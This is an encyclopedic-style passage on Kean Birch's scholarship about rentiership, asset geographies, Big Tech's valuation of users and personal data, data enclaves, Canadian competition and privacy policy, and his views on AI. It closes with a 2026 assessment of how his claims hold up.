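Birch and Ward wrote their history of rent to introduce a special issue of a geography journal. They opened with what they called a provocation, the claim that rentiership increasingly dominates capitalism at the expense of entrepreneurship. They understood entrepreneurship as making profits by producing and selling new goods and services. Birch was testing a similar idea in his 2018–2023 project on rentiership. According to York University's *From Entrepreneurship to Rentiership*, the project involved fieldwork on social media in San Francisco, biotechnology in South East England and AI in Toronto.

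The special issue includes studies of rural land in Laos, the financing of renewable energy in the United States, and care homes in British Columbia that investors had turned into assets. Brett Christophers, who had earlier criticized Birch's account of monopoly, found that rentiership had become a dominant feature of the British economy and attributed this to monetary, fiscal and property policies. Birch and Ward also cited the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality grows when the return on capital exceeds the rate of economic growth.

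This evidence shows that rentiership is widespread, but it is weaker evidence of displacement. The editors sought papers about rent, so the cases cannot show what share of all business income comes from rent. Piketty's figures cannot show this either, because his "capital" includes factories as well as land and patents. Christophers's study comes closest because it covers a whole national economy, though only one. Birch and Ward acknowledged that the question was still open and described the contrast with entrepreneurship as a useful simplification.

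Some of their contributors objected to the contrast. Elena Baglioni, Liam Campling and Gerard Hanlon thought it implied a good, productive capitalism that rentiers had spoiled. They agreed that intangible assets gave companies power over their suppliers but doubted that this made capitalism fundamentally different. Christophers and Miles Kenney-Lazar denied that rentiership is worse than capitalist exploitation in general. It can also be hard to say whether a company is a rentier or an entrepreneur. A drug company, for example, may develop a new medicine and then use a patent to keep the price high. It seems more accurate to apply the words to activities than to whole firms.

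### The geographers' criticism

*Dialogues in Human Geography* published Birch and Ward's article on asset geographies with four commentaries, and the two replied in *Struggling over new asset geographies* (Birch and Ward, 2024). Eve Chiapello, who studies finance and accounting, objected that they had mixed up two meanings of "asset". Accountants use the word for a resource on a company's balance sheet that the company can use in its business, while asset managers use it for a financial instrument with a certain risk and return. She thought they had neglected the accounting meaning, and that what remained overlapped too much with financialization.

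Birch and Ward accepted the distinction but said that newer accounting rules had blurred it. They also argued that turning something into an asset can create obligations for people who never signed a contract. Governments that adopt asset management, for instance, can commit future citizens to costs that do not appear today.

According to Birch and Ward, Thomas Purcell made a more fundamental criticism: that they concentrated on how people value assets and neglected value as something objective, which Marxists trace to production. For Purcell, the price of an asset is just the amount of capital that would yield the same income at the prevailing rate of interest.

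In the patent example, the $10 million a year is the rent, and the interest rate affects only the price that investors put on it. When the rate fell from 8% to 5%, the owner became $75 million richer without collecting any more rent. It would be a mistake to attribute both the rent and the rise in price to rentiership, but Birch and Ward's broad use of the word makes this easy to do.

In reply, they said that Purcell took the income as given, when in practice nobody knows what an asset will earn. Financiers have to guess, and their guesses have real effects. This criticism is correct, but it does not settle where the income eventually comes from.

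Kendra Strauss and Stefan Ouma were more willing to accept the concept in *Defetishizing the asset form* (2024). Ouma called on geographers to make property ownership, and the financial schemes based on it, a political issue. Strauss wanted more attention to labor, including unpaid care work, and to the uneven effects of inflation.

Birch and Ward thought inflation might be the most urgent subject. Central banks were raising interest rates to control it, after a decade in which low rates had supported the prices of housing and other assets. If the discount rate rose from 5% to 8%, the patent worth $200 million would be worth $125 million again. They argued that much of the political economy of richer countries had come to depend on high asset values, and that elites would find it hard to accept the losses.

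## Personal data, Big Tech and artificial intelligence

Around 2018 Birch turned to the digital economy. In November 2018 he published an opinion article in the *Globe and Mail* about what could happen if personal data became a private asset. The subject suited his theory of assets and rents. Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google) and Meta (Facebook), the five firms he calls Big Tech, had become the most valuable companies in the United States, although several of them did not charge most of their users. By 2021 they made up about a quarter of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

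In *Automated neoliberalism?* (2020), Birch connected this subject to his older question of whether markets really organize society by examining markets that run on digital technology. People can game such markets. In *Personal Data Governance in the Big Tech Era* (2023), a policy briefing that cites the article, Birch gave the example of Oobah Butler, a British journalist who got a fake restaurant to the top of TripAdvisor's London rankings. Businesses called click farms also sell likes, views and followers.

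### Whether technology firms value data or users

*Data as asset?* (Birch, Cochrane and Ward, 2021) examines how Big Tech measures and values personal data. In *Exploring how personal data is accounted for, governed, and valued*, DT Cochrane recalled planning to interview people in Britain or California before the pandemic made travel impossible. The three researchers instead used company accounts and about ten years of earnings calls, in which executives present results to investors and take questions from analysts.

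The three researchers began with the 200 largest American corporations. Intangible assets, such as patents and brands, had grown from less than 1% of these firms' assets to more than 30% in 2016, when they overtook tangible assets such as buildings and machines. Intangibles made up a smaller share at Amazon, Google and Facebook, though one might expect a larger share if personal data explained Big Tech's success. They were less than 10% of assets at Amazon and Google and 15% at Facebook, according to *What Kind of Asset is Our Digital Personal Data?* (2021), a summary the researchers wrote for a Duke University law school blog. All three firms had more than doubled the tangible share of their assets since going public.

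These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because accounting rules generally let a company record an intangible asset it bought but not one it built up itself. A firm could therefore hold very valuable data without recording any of it. Birch and his co-authors could not tell where data would appear in the accounts, so they turned to the calls.

In the calls, the phrase "personal data" came up only a few times in nearly a decade. Analysts mostly wanted to know how the firms would make money from their users. Birch and colleagues concluded that these firms treat users and their measured activity as the asset, more than the data itself.

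A company cannot legally own its users' personal data, but it can turn users into assets. It first sets standards for who counts as a user and what counts as use. It then draws users into an "ecosystem" of devices, apps and services, and uses contracts and technical restrictions to control the figures on their activity. Investors put a present value on the expected revenue, which may come from subscriptions, as at Microsoft, or from selling access to users, as at Facebook. Birch and his co-authors called this "techcraft", after the political scientist James C. Scott's work on how states make their populations easier to measure and govern.

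They also disagreed in part with Shoshana Zuboff, whose book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* argues that technology firms sell predictions of people's behaviour. In their view, user figures can be valuable whether or not an advertisement changes what people do. This also makes them fragile, because bots can fake them. In 2023 Birch repeated a warning from Tim Hwang, a former Google employee, that online advertising could lose much of its value. He said this could happen in the near future but gave no date, so the warning is hard to test.

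The calls are good evidence of how investors judge these firms but weaker evidence of what gives the firms their advantage, since a company facing privacy regulators has good reason to talk about "users" rather than data in public. Birch still called personal data "the defining asset of the digital economy" in the 2023 briefing. Both statements can be true if data is what makes users profitable. But they suggest different policies, because a government worried about data would limit its collection, while one worried about captive users would make it easier for them to leave.

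### Four kinds of digital rent

In *Big Tech*, Birch and Cochrane (2021) defined four kinds of "digital rentiership", all of which depend on ecosystems. The article was published online in May 2021 and in a 2022 issue of *Science as Culture*.

- Enclave rents come from controlling an ecosystem, its data and its rules. Facebook began requiring new users of its Oculus virtual reality headsets to have a Facebook account, and added data from the headsets to what it already held. On Apple's devices, Spotify was harder to use than Apple Music.
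- Expected monopoly rents come from investors' belief that a firm will dominate its market. The belief raises the firm's share price and lets it borrow cheaply, which helps it buy up competitors. Amazon was the main example.
- Engagement rents come from differences between users, much as Ricardo's rents came from differences between fields. In a free mobile game, the most valuable players are the ones most inclined to spend money inside the game. Companies can track these players individually and aim advertising at them.
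- Reflexivity rents come from exploiting the rules of an ecosystem. A click farm does this by paying people to behave like interested users. A platform can also do it by changing its own rules to take a larger share of each sale.

Enclave rents fit Birch's general definition of rent best, since the income plainly depends on control. Expected monopoly rents are harder to identify. One of the examples was Proposition 22, a 2020 California vote that let ride-hailing companies keep treating drivers as contractors instead of employees. Uber and Lyft together gained about $13 billion in market value. But the two firms compete, and cheaper labour would raise the profits of both without making either a monopoly. Reflexivity rents raise a different problem, because a click farm does not own or control the ecosystem it exploits.

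Birch has also written about "data rentiership" with Margaret Chiappetta and Anna Artyushina. A 2021 commentary from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy summarized their view that Facebook extracts rent from its users in the form of data, and that users stay because no other app reaches as many of the people they know. The commentator did not accept that data is a resource like oil or gold, but Birch himself had already rejected the comparison with oil in the title of a 2019 article. Data is easy to copy, so it becomes scarce only when somebody controls access to it, and Birch is interested in that control.

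### *Data Enclaves* and parasitic innovation

Birch brought these studies together in the short book *Data Enclaves* (2023). A data enclave is a private ecosystem in which one company controls the data that people generate and sets the terms on which others can use it. The book's main case is Google's advertising system. Google acts for both buyers and sellers of online advertising, so it can exploit its position between them. Birch concluded that "there are no markets anymore", meaning that what looks like a market is often one company's private system.

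The book's other main idea is "parasitic innovation", by which Birch means innovation that strengthens a firm's hold on people or extracts more from them, with little benefit to the public. This can include locking in users or finding a way around a regulation. Another of the book's cases is the dating app Tinder, which charged some users more than others. Birch had warned in 2020 that firms use personal data to find the highest price each person will pay.

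In his York University profile, Birch describes a "post-innovation condition" in which parasitic innovation is derailing whole economies, and calls the present the "scam-stage of capitalism". He places this stage within a theory of long waves, in which economies pass through recurring periods of technological change.

Muhammad Bilal, whose review of the book in *Science & Technology Studies* lists a York University email address, admired how it combined STS with political economy and accounting. However, he said it offered little evidence beyond a few cases such as Google and Tinder, and paid little attention to the Global South. One of Birch's current projects, on the value of data in Africa, may help address the second criticism.

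The claim that markets have disappeared is too strong, and Birch's own research contains evidence against it. In an earnings call for the last quarter of 2020, Facebook's executives named Apple as one of their biggest competitors, and Apple was planning privacy features that threatened Facebook's advertising income. Monopoly and competition can exist together, as Christophers had argued against Birch's earlier book. It is safer to say that ecosystems compete with each other but allow little free competition inside them.

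Parasitic innovations are also hard to identify. A company that checks every app in its store protects customers from harmful software, but the same checks let it keep competitors out. Birch's definition of rent has a similar problem because it has no benchmark for excess.

### Proposals for Canadian law

Birch has asked governments to regulate what companies do with data as well as how much of a market they control. In the October 2020 article *This is how Canada should deal with Big Tech*, he called for a full account of Big Tech firms' data holdings. He wanted companies to collect data only for a single stated purpose and a limited time, without sharing it with third parties. He also wanted limits on automated decisions for which nobody is accountable.

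The 2023 briefing dealt with who should control personal data. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl have proposed making companies pay people for their data. Birch objected that one person's data is worth little alone, and that payment would not stop firms from drawing conclusions about people who refused to sell. He preferred an idea he credited to Barbara Prainsack, whose work concerns health data. A public trust would hold everyone's data and allow only uses with a direct and identifiable benefit to society. The public could then rule out some uses altogether, such as profiling marginalized groups.

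By April 2024, Birch had also written an article in the *Globe and Mail*, listed by YFile, about personal data as a collective asset. Its headline called for Canada to build a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, by monetizing personal data. It is not obvious how such a fund fits with the trust, because a fund that depends on data for its income would have a reason to allow profitable uses as well as beneficial ones.

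In March 2023, Birch and 'Damola Adediji, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Ottawa, published the report *Rethinking Canada's Competition Policy in the Digital Economy*. They reviewed English-language investigations and reforms from around the world to find lessons for Canada's Competition Act, and submitted the report to the government's review of competition policy. In York University's *Report tackles big tech, personal data collection ahead of Canada's competition policy* (2023), Birch said the existing policy did not properly address the mass collection of personal data. In *Safeguarding Personal Data Should Be Key To Competition Reform*, Birch and Adediji urged Canadian policymakers to follow President Biden in promising both stronger competition law and stricter limits on data collection.

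Canada's Parliament strengthened competition law by introducing a new ceiling on penalties in 2022, before Birch and Adediji's report, and raising it in 2023, according to a note by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, *Eye-watering but not unconstitutional penalties* (2026). The Commissioner of Competition has since sought a penalty from Google of three times the benefit it gained from the alleged conduct, or 3% of its worldwide revenue if that benefit cannot reasonably be calculated. By March 2026 the Competition Tribunal had dismissed Google's claim that such penalties were unconstitutional. There is no sign that the report caused the 2023 change, and larger penalties do not in themselves limit data collection.

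Bill C-27, which the government tabled in June 2022, dealt with data more directly, covering consumer privacy, a data protection tribunal and the regulation of AI. In *Digital charter bill will do little to protect Canadians' personal data*, Birch welcomed the bill as a sign that the government took the subject seriously, but thought it would mostly preserve existing practice. He noted that it would stop businesses from making consent to data collection a condition of service, though he wondered how anyone would enforce this.

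His main objection concerned what he called "emergent data". Data becomes more valuable and more revealing when companies combine many people's records. A lender with detailed records on thousands of borrowers, for example, can use patterns in them to judge a new applicant who never agreed to share such information about herself. A law that relies on individual consent does not protect her. Birch also disliked the bill's provisions for "implicit" consent, and wanted people to be able to state how companies may not use their data.

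C-27 lapsed without becoming law when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. By July 2026 there was a newer bill, C-36, described in the headline of an opinion piece in Digital Journal as rewriting the rules on AI and privacy.

### Views on artificial intelligence

Birch came to AI mainly through his work on data. In January 2020 he argued in the *Toronto Star* that AI needed "firm regulation" instead of the "agile" governance then popular. He later warned that firms with large stores of personal data would have a head start in AI, because developers need large datasets to train it.

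He took a harsher view of generative AI. By April 2024 the *Globe and Mail* had published an article of his under a headline describing the technology as "simply a waste of our time". Editors often write the headlines, so this one may be blunter than his argument. YFile described the article's subject as the technology's social costs.

Birch made a more careful argument in *Do Artifacts Have Political Economy?*, an article published in August 2025. The title refers to a 1980 essay by the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued that technologies can have politics. In Winner's best-known example, the planner Robert Moses built low bridges over roads near New York, which kept out buses and therefore many poor and Black people. Historians have since disputed the story. Winner also thought that some technologies favour certain politics whatever their design. In his view, some require a particular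 form of power, as an atomic bomb requires a central chain of command, while others are only strongly compatible with one, as explained by 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities.

The conference version of *Do artefacts have political economy?* (Birch, 2024) applied the same distinction to the economy. Advertising technology was the strong case because it has a particular political economy built into it. This seems right for systems whose purpose is to track people and sell access to them. AI was the weak case because it is compatible with an economy of large private owners but could also exist under other arrangements, which leaves more room for policy. Birch was especially concerned about lock-in, where early choices about a technology make other economic arrangements difficult later.

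*Artificial Intentions* (2026), a paper on AI in government, uses Winner to make the stronger claim that AI is inherently political because it creates demand for particular kinds of data, expertise and infrastructure. The two views may be closer than they seem, because a government that has built its services around one supplier's AI could find it very hard to change.

In September 2025 Birch commented on the remedies an American judge had ordered against Google for monopolizing search. A *Financial Post* headline that month called the penalties light and suggested they could create a dilemma for Canada. Eric Chaffee, a law professor, was more positive in the same newspaper, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Eric Chaffee explains how Google antitrust order could reshape competition* (2025). He thought making Google share data and end exclusive contracts could still change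 competition in search and AI. Birch's theory gives some support to this view, since enclave rents depend on keeping data from competitors.

Birch now has a project on the governance and political economy of AI, funded through his research chair. He does not appear to have published anything on AI in 2026 so far. He also does not appear to have made any public statement on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, or on the risk that AI could cause human extinction.

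### How the claims hold up in 2026

Generative AI can no longer fairly be called "waste". In May 2026, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that an OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results.

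AI has also done well in breast cancer screening. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, reported on a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. This is evidence against dismissing AI in general, but Birch did not do that. The system in the trial helped to read X-ray images, so the trial provides little evidence about generative AI. None of these results settles whether generative AI's social costs are too high, or who should bear them.

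The falling cost of AI is a different test of the theory of rent. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Suppose a company expects to earn $10 million next year by selling access to one AI model. If that income then fell 13-fold each year, the model would be worth only about $10 million today at a discount rate of 8%, compared with $125 million for the patent that earned $10 million every year. The example assumes that prices follow costs and that customers do not buy more as prices fall. Under those assumptions, a company can expect little lasting rent from one fixed level of ability.

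However, Birch mostly attributes rent to control of users, data and ecosystems. A company with a billion users could benefit from cheaper AI, because it would pay less to run the services that keep them. Epoch's estimate is therefore much stronger evidence against lasting rents from any one model than against Birch's enclave rents. Earning money by continually developing better models is also closer to what Birch calls entrepreneurship.

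Cecilia Rikap, an economist at University College London, offers a rival explanation, which she calls "intellectual monopoly". She puts more weight on knowledge than on users, arguing that leading technology firms draw on research by universities and smaller companies, keep much of the resulting knowledge to themselves, and use it to stay ahead. This fits falling prices fairly well, because a firm can lose its income from an old model and still profit from knowing how to build the next one. The Google remedies may help to test the two explanations. Birch's emphasis on data enclaves would gain support if competitors caught up once they had Google's data, while Rikap's explanation would look stronger if they still fell behind.
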